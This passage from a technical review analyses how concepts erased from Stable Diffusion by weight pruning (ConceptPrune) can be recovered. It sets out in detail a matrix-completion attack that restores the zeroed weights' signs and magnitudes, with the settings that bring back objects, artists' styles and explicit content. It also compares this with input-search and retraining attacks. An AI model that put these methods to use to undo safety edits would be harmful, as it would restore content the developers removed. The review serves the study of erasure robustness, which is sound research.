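Retrained weights are harder to reason about. Erasure raises the error on churches that training had reduced, so the gradient in the erased model highlights the weights whose adjustment would bring churches back fastest. These may include many of the weights that *SalUn* edited, but they need not, because a model can be repaired in many ways. Any measured overlap would also have to be compared with the overlap expected by chance. Two unrelated masks that each cover half of a model would share about half of their weights, so an attacker whose rerun recovered 60% of *SalUn*'s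 mask would have learned little.

CeFlune finds modules by the difference between their responses to the concept and to an empty prompt. Part of its training objective then pulls each selected module's response to the concept towards the original model's response to an empty prompt. A successful erasure therefore shrinks the difference that a second search would use to find the modules.

Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Finding DoRI*, reran a locator after pruning, though they studied memorised training images, not concepts. They used NeMo, which looks for neurons in the cross-attention value matrices that are unusually active when a prompt triggers a memorised image. After pruning those neurons, they searched for other inputs that still produced the image and ran NeMo again on those. It selected different weights for different inputs, and the image could still be recovered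 after several rounds. Because they pruned weights without retraining them, the experiment can't show how far retraining would shift a mask.

### Whether a concept has a place in the weights

All these methods assume that a concept depends on some weights much more than on others. The best evidence for this is that small edits work. For example, zeroing about 0.12% of a model's weights is enough to suppress churches for ordinary prompts. When Chavhan and colleagues combined the masks for several objects, a classifier recognised the erased objects in only 7% of images, so the separate edits did not interfere much with each other. They also pruned the weights that their method linked to men, and the model then drew women for prompts naming professions, with a success rate of 87% across 35 professions.

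Fan and colleagues compared *SalUn*'s mask with random masks while erasing aeroplanes from a small diffusion model. Random masks turned some outputs into noise and made pictures of other classes worse. The choice of weights visibly mattered, although this comparison rests on sample images.

The size of a mask is limited evidence of how localized a concept is, because it depends partly on the method's settings. SalUn's median threshold fixes the mask's size in advance, and ConceptPrune's mask is small partly because Chavhan and colleagues chose a small $k$. A successful edit also doesn't show that the concept was stored in the edited weights. UCE suppresses a concept by changing cross-attention, while ConceptPrune does so by changing feed-forward layers. Generating a picture of a church takes many steps of calculation, and disrupting any of several steps can stop the church from appearing.

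Kowalczuk and colleagues make the most direct case against locality. They studied Stable Diffusion 1.4, which reproduces some of its training images almost exactly when given their captions. They pruned the responsible weights with NeMo and, separately, with the Wanda score that ConceptPrune uses. They counted an image as reproduced if at least one of ten attempts came close enough. Given the original captions, the NeMo-pruned model reproduced 20% of the images and the Wanda-pruned model reproduced none.

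They then kept the weights fixed and adjusted the text embedding for 50 steps to reduce the error on the memorised image. The share of images reproduced rose to 99% for NeMo and 72% for Wanda. The same 50 steps almost never reproduced images that the model had not memorised, and doing so reliably took more than 500 steps. This suggests that the 50-step search was not simply forcing the model to draw an arbitrary image. Pruning 10% of the weights with Wanda, instead of 1%, removed the memorised images but badly damaged the model's other output.

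Kowalczuk and colleagues also measured how much masks overlap. For one memorised image they found 100 embeddings, starting from random points, that all produced it. They computed a mask for each embedding and compared the masks in pairs, dividing the number of weights in both by the number in either:

$$\text{agreement}(M, M') = \frac{|M \cap M'|}{|M \cup M'|}.$$

With Wanda, agreement was below 0.6 in most layers. At 0.6, two masks of equal size share three-quarters of their weights. The agreement was still far above chance, since two random masks that each cover 1% of the weights would have an agreement of about 0.005. But masks for different memorised images agreed about as well, so many of the shared weights seem to have little to do with the particular image and may simply score highly for many inputs.

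NeMo's masks agreed more closely, scoring above 0.8 in most layers, but this figure is inflated because NeMo selected no weights in three of the seven layers and the measure counts two empty masks as perfect agreement. In the first layer, where NeMo found most of its weights, agreement was about 0.6.

Kowalczuk and colleagues conclude that memorisation is spread through the model. They removed it more reliably by fine-tuning all the weights against the embeddings their search had found, which cut the share of reproduced images to 2% without harming image quality. The same training with LoRA failed, and they take this as further evidence that the change has to be global. That inference is less secure, because LoRA changes whole matrices, and its failure may have more to do with the low rank of the change than with its location.

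These results don't carry over directly to churches. Kowalczuk and colleagues distinguish removing one photograph of a car from removing cars in general. Each mask in their comparison came from a single, artificially optimised embedding, whereas ConceptPrune computes its scores over many prompts together, so masks for a concept are probably more stable. But the loss of related dog breeds along with the English springer suggests that a concept as broad as "church" is more likely than a single photograph to share weights with related concepts.

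A concept can be recovered from a pruned model even if it is not stored in one place. The erased model differs from the original only in the missing weights, so restoring them exactly would bring churches back, regardless of where else the model stores information about them. An attacker who must compute a mask for retrained weights depends much more on the concept being stored in one place. If the score gives a different mask for each set of prompts, the attacker cannot tell which one matches the developer's edit.

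Locality may also depend on the architecture. Li and colleagues adapted ConceptPrune to Stable Diffusion 3, which uses a transformer in place of the U-Net. Averaged over six concepts, the target was absent from 97.75% of images, but CLIP similarity on ordinary captions fell from 25.37 to 15.16. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the same method had lowered it only from 25.75 to 25.56. Li and colleagues were testing ConceptPrune as a rival to their own method, and other settings might have reduced similarity less. Still, the evidence that a concept sits in a small, separable set of feed-forward weights comes mainly from older models.

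## Inferring the missing weights from those that remain

An attacker who has found the zeros still needs values to replace them. Getting a value's sign wrong does far more damage than getting its magnitude wrong. Zhang and colleagues showed this with an idealised test that requires the original model. They erased concepts with ConceptPrune, then refilled the missing weights either with their true magnitudes and random signs, or with their true signs and magnitudes drawn at random from the surviving weights of the same neuron.

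The true signs brought back much of the erased concept, but the random signs did worse than the zeros. The appendix cites a table for the exact figures, but that table reports the results for *Scissorhands* and *SalUn*.

### Why signs matter more than magnitudes

Restoring pruned weights with random signs is worse than leaving them at zero. Suppose pruning removes a weight of 0.5 whose input is 4, so the output loses 2.0. If an attacker restores the weight as −0.5, the output is off by 4.0. With random signs, half of the errors vanish and the other half double, so the average squared error rises from 4 to 8. With the right sign, any magnitude below twice the true one reduces the error. Restoring the weight as 0.2 or 0.8, for example, reduces it from 2.0 to 1.2.

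In whole rows, too, the signs of the weights matter more than their magnitudes. If the weights follow a bell curve, a row with the right signs but unrelated magnitudes has a cosine similarity of about 0.64 to the original row. Keeping the right signs and giving every weight the same magnitude raises the similarity to about 0.80. A row with the right magnitudes but random signs has an average similarity of zero.

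Earlier evidence that signs matter comes from research on "lottery tickets", small networks hidden inside larger ones. Researchers find them by training a network, deleting its smallest weights, resetting the others to their values before training, and training again. The smaller network learns well from these starting values but badly from new random ones. To find out why, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, replaced the starting values with new random numbers, shuffled them among the surviving weights, or gave every weight in a layer the same magnitude. All three changes made the network learn worse unless the new values kept the original signs. With those signs, even a single magnitude per layer worked about as well as the original values.

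Another experiment by Zhou and colleagues is closer to the attack because it involves no retraining. They took an untrained network and kept only the weights that would become large in training without changing sign. On handwritten digits, where guessing gives 10% accuracy, this network reached 79%. When they replaced the surviving weights with a constant of the same sign, accuracy rose to 86%. On a harder set of small photographs, it rose from 24% to 41%. Full training gave 98% on the digits and 78% on the photographs, so the signs produced a rough version of the trained network, although the choice of which weights to keep also carried information from training. The largest network had only 4.3 million weights.

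### Matrix completion

Zhang and colleagues estimate the missing signs by matrix completion, which fills the gaps in a table by assuming that a few patterns explain most of it. *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization* (Candès and Recht, 2008) gives the example of film ratings. Each customer rates only a few films, but if a few factors determine people's tastes, the known ratings can be enough to predict the others. The table of ratings then has low rank. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix contains a million numbers, but if its rank is 10, only 19,900 of them can vary freely.

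A small example shows how the known entries determine a missing one. The first row below is the row 0.5, −0.2, 0.1 from earlier, after pruning has removed its first weight:

$$\begin{pmatrix} ? & -0.2 & 0.1 \\ 1.0 & -0.4 & 0.2 \\ -1.5 & 0.6 & -0.3 \end{pmatrix}$$

If the matrix has rank one, the first row is a multiple of the second. Its two known weights are half of those below them, so the missing weight must be half of 1.0:

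$$M_{11} = \frac{M_{12}\,M_{21}}{M_{22}} = \frac{-0.2 \times 1.0}{-0.4} = 0.5.$$

This calculation is more reliable for the sign than for the magnitude. If the second weight in the first row were −0.3 instead of −0.2, the formula would give 0.75, which is 50% too large but has the right sign. An error changes the sign of the answer only if it changes the sign of one of the three numbers in the formula.

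If pruning had removed the entire first row, the remaining weights would not be enough to recover it. Any multiple of the second row would fit, including negative multiples, so even the signs would be unknown. Candès and Recht point out that no method can recover a row or column that is missing entirely. ConceptPrune is unlikely to empty a row, because at each step it selects only a small share of the row's weights. It is more likely to empty a column, because the pruned weights tend to cluster in columns.

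Real matrices are too large to work out by hand, and searching directly for the lowest-rank matrix that fits the known entries is impractical. Candès and Recht instead minimise the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values. Each singular value is the strength of one of the patterns that make up the matrix. In the small example, the nuclear norm is lowest when the missing weight has its true value.

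| Value in the gap | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.41 |
| 0 | 2.18 |
| 0.5 | 2.05 |
| 1.0 | 2.40 |

If the whole row is missing, the nuclear norm is lowest when the row contains only zeros, so completion would leave the row as pruning left it.

### The SoftImpute cycle

Zhang and colleagues use an algorithm called SoftImpute, which looks for the matrix $M$ that solves

$$\min_M \ \frac{1}{2}\sum_{(i,j)\ \text{known}} (X_{ij} - M_{ij})^2 + \lambda \lVert M \rVert_* .$$

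Here $X$ is the pruned matrix and $\lVert M \rVert_*$ is the nuclear norm of $M$. The first term measures how far $M$ departs from the surviving weights, and the second penalises complicated matrices. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Fill the gaps with the current guesses, which are zeros at the start.
2. Split the filled matrix into patterns with a singular value decomposition.
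3. Subtract $\lambda$ from every singular value, drop the patterns whose value falls to zero or below, and add up the others.
4. Take new guesses for the gaps from the result, put the known weights back and start again, until the guesses stop changing.

For the three-by-three matrix with $\lambda = 0.2$, the guesses for the missing weight are 0.07, 0.13 and 0.17 after the first three rounds and settle at about 0.30. With $\lambda = 0.05$ they settle at about 0.43. The sign is right from the first round, but the magnitude stays below the true value of 0.5 because step 3 shrinks every pattern. *Inference and Uncertainty Quantification for Noisy Matrix Completion* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2019) describes this shrinkage as an unavoidable bias of methods with such a penalty and shows how to correct it. The attack does not need the correction because it replaces the magnitudes.

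*Regularization methods for learning incomplete matrices* (2009) runs the cycle for a series of values of $\lambda$, from large to small, and starts each run from the previous answer. This saves time because each run's first guess is already close. Zhang and colleagues complete the matrix in each feed-forward layer separately, computing only the strongest patterns. They report that the attack takes about seven minutes. None of the steps uses an image or a prompt, or runs the model.

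### How many signs are right

To measure sign accuracy, Zhang and colleagues compared their estimates with the original weights for golf balls. They report that the estimates for other concepts had the same distribution. Among the fifth of the estimates with the largest magnitudes, 96% had the right sign. Among the others, 67% did. Together these figures imply an overall accuracy of about 73%:

$$0.2 \times 96\% + 0.8 \times 67\% \approx 73\%.$$

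They also report the accuracy above and below four other cut-offs, and all give the same overall figure to within half a percentage point. Subtracting the results at one cut-off from those at the next shows how quickly accuracy falls as the estimates get smaller. Accuracy is about 90% for estimates between the top 20% and the top 30%, but only 51%, no better than chance, for the smallest tenth.

A toy model helps to explain this. It is an illustration, not something that Zhang and colleagues propose. Suppose each missing weight is the sum of two parts:

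$$w = a + e.$$

The part $a$ follows the patterns that the weight shares with the surviving weights, and completion can estimate it. The part $e$ is the weight's own deviation from those patterns. It follows a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, and nothing in the surviving weights reveals it. If the attacker knows $a$ exactly and uses its sign, the guess is wrong only when $e$ points the other way and is larger than $a$. The chance of a correct sign is therefore

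$$P(\text{correct sign}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{|a|}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. If the shared part is zero, the chance is 50%. If it is as large as the typical deviation, the chance is 84%, and if it is twice as large, 98%. Large estimates are more reliable because a larger deviation is needed to overturn them.

The model can also be compared with the measured figures. If $a$ follows a bell curve too, the overall accuracy depends only on the typical size of $a$ relative to $e$, and a ratio of 0.88 gives the measured 73%. The next table shows the model's predictions for each group of estimates at that ratio.

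| Estimates, ranked by magnitude | Measured sign accuracy | Toy model |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20% | 96% | 93% |
| 20% to 30% | 90% | 85% |
| 30% to 50% | 79% | 77% |
| 50% to 70% | 64% | 68% |
| 70% to 90% | 54% | 59% |
| Bottom 10% | 51% | 52% |

Measured accuracy falls more steeply than in the model, which suggests that the shared part is strong for a minority of the pruned weights and nearly absent for many others. The bell curve has some theoretical support. Chen and colleagues proved that the errors in completed entries are close to a bell curve once the shrinkage is corrected, and experiments in *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) support this. But the proof assumes that the true matrix has low rank and that entries are missing at random.

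The estimated magnitudes are less accurate than the signs. Zhang and colleagues divided the estimates and the true weights into fifths by magnitude and counted how often the groups matched. Of the largest fifth of estimates, 46% were in the largest fifth of true weights and only 1% were in the smallest, compared with the 20% expected by chance for each. The match was much weaker in the middle, where the second fifth of estimates was spread almost evenly over the four largest fifths of true weights. Zhang and colleagues write that their method "effectively reconstructs the original magnitude structure", but this overstates their results, which show that completion can often distinguish the largest weights from the smallest but not much more.

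### Keeping only the largest estimates

Zhang and colleagues discard the small estimates because their signs are close to random. They rank the estimates by magnitude, keep the signs of the top share $K$ and leave the other missing weights at zero. They call this Top-K Sign Retention.

The squared error gives a rough idea of where to stop. Suppose an attacker restores a weight $w$ at its true magnitude, with a chance $p$ of getting the sign right. A right sign leaves no error and a wrong one leaves an error of $2w$, so the average squared error is

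$$(1-p)(2w)^2 = 4(1-p)\,w^2.$$

Leaving the weight at zero gives a squared error of $w^2$, so restoring it is better only if $p$ is above 75%. In the golf-ball figures, accuracy is 79% for the estimates ranked between 30% and 50%, and 64% for the next group. This rule would therefore keep about half of the signs, which is within the range that worked best in practice.

The rule also explains why an attacker should not restore every pruned weight. If large and small weights were equally likely to have the right sign, then at the overall accuracy of 73%, restoring all the pruned weights at their true magnitudes would produce slightly more squared error than leaving them at zero.

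### Why the largest magnitude works

Neuron-max scaling then gives each kept sign the largest magnitude among the remaining weights of the same neuron. In the earlier row, the remaining weights are −0.2 and 0.1, so the attack would restore the first weight as 0.2, but its true value is 0.5. A real matrix has far more weights per row, so the maximum is much larger than a typical weight.

Zhang and colleagues found that the maximum worked better than the average, a more cautious guess, and better than magnitudes drawn at random from the neuron or from the whole layer. With the same signs, mean accuracy on the erased objects was 54% using the maximum and 16% using the average. Within a row, these two choices differ only by a constant factor, so the size of the restored weights must account for the difference in accuracy.

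Part of the explanation may be that larger weights make up for signs that are missing or wrong. Suppose the attacker keeps 60% of the signs and 85% of those are right, which is close to the golf-ball figures. The wrong signs cancel some of the right ones. If all pruned weights had the same magnitude, restoring the kept ones at that magnitude would return only

$$0.60 \times (0.85 - 0.15) = 42\%$$

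of the lost signal. Making the restored weights 2.4 times larger would bring the signal back to full strength, although it would amplify the errors too.

But compensation can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues found that the maximum still worked better than the alternatives in the idealised test, where every sign was correct and none was missing.

Another explanation, which is an inference and not one of their findings, is that a pruned weight's location hints at its magnitude, because ConceptPrune tends to remove the larger weights in each row. Suppose all inputs are equally active, the weights follow a bell curve, and pruning removes the largest 2% of each row. The magnitudes, in standard deviations of the original weights, would be:

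| Weights | Magnitude |
|---|---|
| Pruned weights, average | 2.7 |
| Surviving weights, average | 0.8 |
| Surviving weights, maximum | 2.3 |

The average of the surviving weights would be less than a third of what the attacker needs, while the maximum would be only slightly too small. In a real model the inputs are not equally active, so some large weights survive because their inputs are weak, and the maximum will be too large for some of the pruned weights. The maximum may still often be the better guess. Anyone with the original model could check this by comparing the true magnitudes of the pruned weights with the largest surviving magnitude in each row. If the localisation method ignored the size of the weights, the attacker would have no such hint.

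### Real weight matrices are not exactly low-rank

Candès and Recht proved that minimising the nuclear norm recovers most low-rank matrices perfectly from a small sample of their entries. Recovering an $n \times n$ matrix of low rank $r$ requires on the order of $n^{1.2}\, r \log n$ known entries. ConceptPrune removes so few weights that a large matrix keeps far more entries than that. But the proof requires that the matrix has exactly low rank, that its patterns are spread over many rows and columns, and that the missing entries are in random places. A pruned image generator doesn't clearly meet any of these conditions.

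Completion can restore only what the pruned weights have in common with the surviving ones, because it relies on spread-out patterns. Candès and Recht give the example of a matrix with a single 1 in one corner and zeros everywhere else. An observer who sees a random 90% of the entries will see only zeros one time in ten, and will then have no reason to suspect the 1. Similarly, if part of what makes a model draw churches exists only in the pruned weights, completion can't recover it, because the surviving weights contain no information about it.

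Older research suggests that a network's weights are highly redundant. In *Predicting Parameters in Deep Learning*, Denil, Shakibi and colleagues (2013) predicted more than 95% of a network's weights from the others, in the best case, without losing accuracy. However, their network learned only a small set of weights during training and calculated the others from it, so the predicted weights never had independent values. The clearest examples also came from first-layer image filters, where a weight resembles those for neighbouring pixels, whereas weights in a feed-forward layer deep inside the U-Net have no such neighbours. When Denil and colleagues trained a network with low-rank matrices without choosing the patterns carefully, it performed worse than an ordinary one.

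More recent evidence is less favourable to the attack. Sakai and Ichikawa (2026), in *Sign Lock-In*, studied the signs of trained weights in two vision models and a small language model, because signs are hard to compress. They replaced each weight with its sign (+1 or −1) and found that low-rank matrices approximated the result poorly. Its singular values were almost the same as those of a matrix of random signs. They estimated that storing each sign takes nearly one bit, so the signs have almost no structure to exploit.

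The signs look random largely because they started out random. When Sakai and Ichikawa followed a language model through training, most weights kept their initial sign. A weight can change sign only by passing through zero. Across models with roughly 30 million to more than 10 billion weights, sign changes were rarer in larger models. Zhou and colleagues had already suspected that weights are hard to move across zero during training.

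If the signs in Stable Diffusion were as random as this, completion would get about 50% of them right, not 73%. If every sign in a matrix were as predictable as those of the golf-ball weights, storing a sign would take about 0.73 bits, well below the estimate of nearly one. Sakai and Ichikawa did not test image generators, whose feed-forward layers may simply have more structure than the matrices they studied.

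The toy model offers another way to reconcile the findings, because the pruned weights tend to be large. A weight is most likely to be large when its shared part and its own deviation have the same sign, so the shared part predicts the signs of large weights better than those of small ones. If the shared part accounted for only 5% of the variance in a matrix, it would predict the sign of a random weight correctly 57% of the time, and storing a sign would take about 0.98 bits. Among the largest 2% of weights, it would be right about 73% of the time. The signs in a matrix could therefore look almost random overall even if the shared part predicts many of those that ConceptPrune removes.

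One could test this by hiding weights in an unpruned matrix, completing the matrix, and comparing the sign accuracy for random weights and large ones. Zhang and colleagues report accuracy only for pruned weights. If the signs of random weights were much harder to predict, the attack would depend on ConceptPrune's preference for large weights both to estimate the signs and to choose the magnitudes.

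Sakai and Ichikawa also found that magnitudes are much easier to approximate with a low-rank matrix than signs are, which seems to contradict the attack's success with signs and failure with magnitudes. Magnitudes may be easier to approximate largely because they are never negative. If the weights follow a bell curve, a matrix with the same number in every position accounts for 64% of the sum of the squared magnitudes. That makes the magnitudes easy to compress, but it doesn't help an attacker tell which missing weights are large.

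### Pruned weights are not missing at random

*Exact Error in Matrix Completion* (2024) notes that many general studies of matrix completion assume the missing entries are spread evenly. Which weights ConceptPrune removes depends on their size, so the surviving weights are a biased sample.

Bhattacharya and Chatterjee (2021), in *Matrix completion with data-dependent missingness probabilities*, studied matrices in which an entry's value affects its chance of being visible. They proved that a version of nuclear-norm completion still works as the matrices grow, if the rank stays low, the entries contain no noise and essentially every value has some chance of being visible. In one simulation, with a 100-by-100 matrix of rank 7, the method recovered the hidden entries almost perfectly.

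In that simulation, however, entries at either extreme had an 80% chance of being visible, while entries near zero had a 30% chance. ConceptPrune tends to do the opposite and hide the large entries. The proof allows for this if some large weights remain visible, and some do where the inputs have low activity. But Bhattacharya and Chatterjee assume that visibility depends only on the entry itself. In ConceptPrune it also depends on the activity of the input and on the other weights in the row, so the proof does not cover the attack.

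This bias probably harms the estimated magnitudes more than the signs. ConceptPrune's score uses a weight's magnitude and ignores its sign, so it removes large positive and large negative weights alike. With the largest weights gone, the patterns in the surviving weights look weaker than they were, but there is no obvious reason for them to reverse. Completion would then underestimate the missing weights' magnitudes but still get many of their signs right, and neuron-max scaling replaces those magnitudes.

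An attacker could also try to correct the bias. In *Missing Not at Random in Matrix Completion*, Ma and Chen (2019) estimate how likely each entry was to be hidden, then use these probabilities to correct the completion of the matrix. In their experiments, this improved a variety of completion methods. They estimate the probabilities from the table of visible and hidden positions, which is complete and often follows simple patterns. For a pruned model, that table is the mask, which the attacker already has. Zhang and colleagues do not describe any such correction, so an attacker may be able to do better than 73% sign accuracy.

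## How much of an erased concept comes back

Replacing the zeroed weights with estimates restores a little over half of what ConceptPrune removes. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with twelve classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They erased one class at a time, generated 500 images of it, and measured top-1 accuracy with ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. For every class, they kept the signs of the largest 60% of the estimates and used neuron-max scaling for the magnitudes.

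| Object | Original | Erased | Recovered | Share of the loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parachute | 94% | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| Starfish | 100% | 32% | 80% | 71% |
| Church | 86% | 8% | 63% | 71% |
| Spider web | 96% | 22% | 69% | 64% |
| Golf ball | 81% | 16% | 56% | 62% |
| School bus | 99% | 2% | 60% | 60% |
| Mountain bike | 97% | 1% | 58% | 59% |
| Chain saw | 71% | 0% | 40% | 56% |
| Candle | 97% | 1% | 48% | 49% |
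| Racket | 97% | 4% | 45% | 44% |
| Gas pump | 83% | 7% | 31% | 32% |
| French horn | 99% | 2% | 26% | 25% |
| Average | 92% | 8% | 54% | 55% |

The last column is the gain from the attack divided by the loss from pruning. The paper reports 92.7% as the original model's average, but its twelve rows average 91.7%.

With 500 images, a score near 50% can vary by about four points in either direction by chance, so sampling error cannot explain the gap between parachutes and French horns. Starfish reached the highest accuracy partly because ConceptPrune had left them recognisable in 32% of images. French horns had the lowest accuracy, although the original model drew them almost perfectly.

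For comparison, Zhang and colleagues tried rounding the erased model's weights to 4 bits, a method from research on language models. Unlearning by training can change a language model's weights so little that rounding undoes the change. Rounding is poorly suited to undoing pruning, because a weight of zero normally stays at zero. Average accuracy rose only from 8% to 12%, and nearly all of the gain came from French horns, which rose from 2% to 36%. The attack reached only 26% on French horns, and Zhang and colleagues do not explain why rounding did better. If the 36% figure is right, slightly changing the surviving weights was enough to bring many French horns back, so more of the concept could be recovered from the erased model than the attack recovered.

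### Repair of the other objects

ConceptPrune also damages classes it should preserve. Their average accuracy fell from 93% to 80% after pruning, and the attack raised it to 91%. The preserved classes regained about 82% of their lost accuracy, compared with 55% for the erased ones.

This makes the recovery more convincing, because a model that put a church into every picture would score well on churches and badly on everything else. It also suggests that many of the pruned weights were not specific to the erased object. Completion relies on shared patterns, so it may well restore abilities that many objects share better than details specific to French horns.

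Some of the gain on the erased objects may also come from repairing general damage. If pruning did the same general damage to churches as to everything else, repairing that damage would account for roughly 11 of the 46 points that the attack regained on average. The rest would have to come from weights that matter more for the erased object.

Erasing a concept can damage closely related concepts more than unrelated ones. When Li and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style with ConceptPrune, a classifier failed to find the styles of five other artists in 39% of the images meant to show them, compared with 6% for the original model. For five unrelated objects, the failure rate was 0.9%, compared with 0.7%. Zhang and colleagues do not report separately on related concepts, so their results don't show whether the attack repairs a related style as well as it repairs an unrelated object.

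The repair also gives people who have no interest in the erased concept a reason to fill in the zeroed weights. Someone who only wanted better pictures of dogs from a pruned model could bring churches back by accident.

### Artists' styles and explicit content

For artists, Zhang and colleagues used 50 prompts for each of five painters. The average CLIP similarity fell from 0.31 to 0.25 and then returned to 0.30, but that range is too narrow to conclude much from.

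The CLIP score is more informative here. It is the share of prompts for which the original model's image matches the prompt better than the other model's image does. Two equally good models should score about 0.5, even if their images differ. The average was 0.82 after erasure and 0.51 after the attack, so by this measure the recovered models were about as good as the original.

Scores varied widely between painters. Monet's fell only from 1.0 to 0.76, so the original model still did better on 38 of the 50 prompts. Dalí's fell from 0.70 to 0.26, so the recovered model usually did better than the original, perhaps because it followed the named subject more closely. Recovery also improved general image quality. On everyday captions, the original model's FID (lower is better) was 18.4. Pruning raised it to between 20 and 25, and recovery brought it back down to between 18.6 and 19.5.

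Explicit content came back much less fully. The table shows how many images a nudity detector flagged for each of three sets of prompts. The last column gives the lowest and highest counts across the settings Zhang and colleagues tried.

| Prompts in the set | Original | Erased | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,703 | 461 | 74 | 50 to 120 |
| 1,000 | 785 | 57 | 136 to 173 |
| 101 | 101 | 22 | 23 to 53 |

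Even at the highest counts, the three sets regained only 12%, 16% and 39% of the detections lost to erasure. In one setting, the largest set had fewer detections than with the erased model, although Zhang and colleagues write that detections increased substantially on all three sets.

These counts come from the paper's appendix and differ from those in the main text. The main text lists 57 and 22 detections for the original model on the two smaller sets, but those are the erased model's counts, so this looks like a copying error. The main text's counts after the attack (118, 172 and 57) don't match any single setting in the appendix.

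### Choosing how many signs to keep

Accuracy depends heavily on the share of estimated signs that the attacker keeps. Zhang and colleagues tried five shares on four objects.

| Signs kept | Golf ball | Parachute | Church | Gas pump | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 46% | 29% | 11% | 1% | 22% |
| 80% | 75% | 37% | 12% | 5% | 32% |
| 60% | 56% | 71% | 62% | 30% | 55% |
| 40% | 58% | 59% | 55% | 37% | 52% |
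| 20% | 34% | 26% | 35% | 24% | 30% |
| None (erased model) | 16% | 6% | 8% | 7% | 9% |

Keeping 80% of the signs worked for golf balls, but it produces recognisable churches in 12% of images, while keeping 60% produces them in 62% of images. An attacker who reused the golf ball setting for churches might conclude that the attack had failed.

Sign accuracy does not obviously explain why the best share differs, since the estimates had the same distribution for every concept. The sensitivity to this share seems to come from the large magnitudes of the restored weights. When these weights had the neuron's average magnitude instead of its maximum, accuracy on churches stayed between 11% and 20% whatever share was kept. A wrong sign does much more harm at the maximum magnitude. Restoring every gas-pump sign at that magnitude left gas pumps recognisable in 1% of images, fewer than if the attacker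 had done nothing.

These results mean that the description of the attack as data-free needs qualifying, because the calculation uses no images but an attacker has to look at the model's output to find the best share for a concept. This is easy for churches. An attacker could generate ten images at each of the five settings and expect about one church at 80% and six at 60%. That requires much less than a set of training images, but more than the weights alone.

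An attacker who didn't want to inspect the outputs could copy a published setting. The main results use 60% for every object, so the 54% average doesn't depend on a separate choice for each one. Zhang and colleagues may have picked 60% after seeing how these objects responded, which would inflate the average somewhat. A rough check is to use the table to find the share that works best on three of the objects and apply it to the fourth. This selects 40% for parachutes and 60% for the other three, and gives an average accuracy of 52%. Choosing the best share for each object separately gives 61%. Inspecting the outputs therefore adds about nine points on these four objects, and most of the recovery doesn't need it.

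That check covers one model and one erasure method. For a different generator, the attacker would have no published setting to copy. The attacker could instead look for one by pruning a second concept from the erased model, filling only the new zeros and seeing which share brings that concept back. The gap between golf balls and gas pumps suggests that this would give a reasonable setting but not always the best one.

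### Recovery without the edit locations

Other attacks recover erased concepts without using the edit locations. Some leave the weights unchanged and search for inputs that make the edited model generate the concept, while others retrain the model.

Li and colleagues ran five input searches on versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that they had edited with ConceptPrune. They tested six concepts: four objects, Van Gogh's style and nudity. The searches' average success rates ranged from 6% to 74%, with a mean of 46%. The weakest search did worse than ordinary prompts, which had already produced the erased concept in 12% of images.

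Retraining worked better, though it was tried on only one concept, Van Gogh's style. It used small added modules, trained on 2,000 pictures in that style that the original model had generated. After the modules were trained briefly, a classifier found the style in more than 80% of the ConceptPrune model's images, up from about 26%.

Tae, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also retrain the erased model in *Concept Score Relearning*, using the original model as a teacher. Their attack needs no collected pictures of the concept and no knowledge of the erasure method. In models edited with ConceptPrune, it raised the rate of explicit images from 24% to 55% for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from 9% to 52% for FLUX.1-dev, a newer transformer-based generator. Zhang and colleagues tested their own attack only on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

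*Erased or Dormant?* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) has the most comparable measurements. It used the same classifier and six of the same objects, but erased them with ESD and UCE. One of its attacks reverses ESD's training target, apparently with the original model as a guide. The other, DreamBooth, is an ordinary method for teaching a generator a new subject from a few pictures. Reversing the target restored objects erased with ESD to 77%, slightly above the original model's 75%. On the six shared objects it reached 86%, compared with 48% for filling the zeros after ConceptPrune. It brought French horns back in every image, so they are not hard to recover in general.

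| Attack | Erasure method and concepts | What the attacker needs besides the erased model | Concept present before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling the zeros (Zhang and colleagues) | ConceptPrune, 12 objects | Concept's name, to check the result | 8%, then 54% |
| Input searches (Li and colleagues) | ConceptPrune, 6 concepts | Varies; some need example images or the original model | 12%, then 6% to 74% |
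| Retraining (Li and colleagues) | ConceptPrune, Van Gogh's style | Images from the original model | 26%, then over 80% |
| Retraining (Tae and colleagues) | ConceptPrune, explicit content | Original model | 24%, then 55% |
| Retraining (Liu and Zhang) | ESD, 10 objects | Example images or, apparently, the original model | 0.5%, then 47% or 77% |
| Retraining (Liu and Zhang) | UCE, 10 objects | Example images or, apparently, the original model | 11%, then 58% or 49% |

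In the last two rows, the first result is for DreamBooth and the second for reversing ESD's target. For UCE, Liu and Zhang report the second result as 59% in their text, but the rows of their table average 49%.

The percentages in the table measure different things. Zhang and colleagues count every image that the recovered model produces. One of the input searches in Li and colleagues' comparison scored 69%, but it generates 30 candidates for each prompt and succeeds if any of them shows the concept. If the candidates were independent, a 4% chance of success for each would be enough to reach that figure. The detection criteria also differ. An object must be the classifier's top prediction, while an artist's style only needs to be among the top ten.

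The choice of concepts also matters. UnlearnDiffAtk, one of the input searches, succeeded against ConceptPrune 61% of the time in Li and colleagues' tests and 16% of the time in those of Tae and colleagues, who tested only explicit content and used a strict definition. Results also differed before any attack. After ConceptPrune had erased churches, Li and colleagues still found them in 24% of images, while Zhang and colleagues found them in 8%.

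Despite these differences, nothing in the table suggests that knowing the edit locations makes recovery more complete. Recovery isn't clearly faster either, since Liu and Zhang's retraining took four to seven minutes and filling the zeros takes about seven. The advantage is that the attacker doesn't need the original model, pictures of the concept or any training. Unlike an input search, which has to be repeated for each image, filling the zeros also produces a model that responds to ordinary prompts.

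This advantage matters less for a concept like churches, because anyone can find pictures of them and *LURE* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to retrain an erased model on example images so that several concepts return at once. Zhang and colleagues tested only one concept at a time. Filling the zeros matters more when the original is private and pictures of the concept are scarce. Even then, other methods may work, because Li and colleagues cite a study in which an erased concept reappeared after training on unrelated data.

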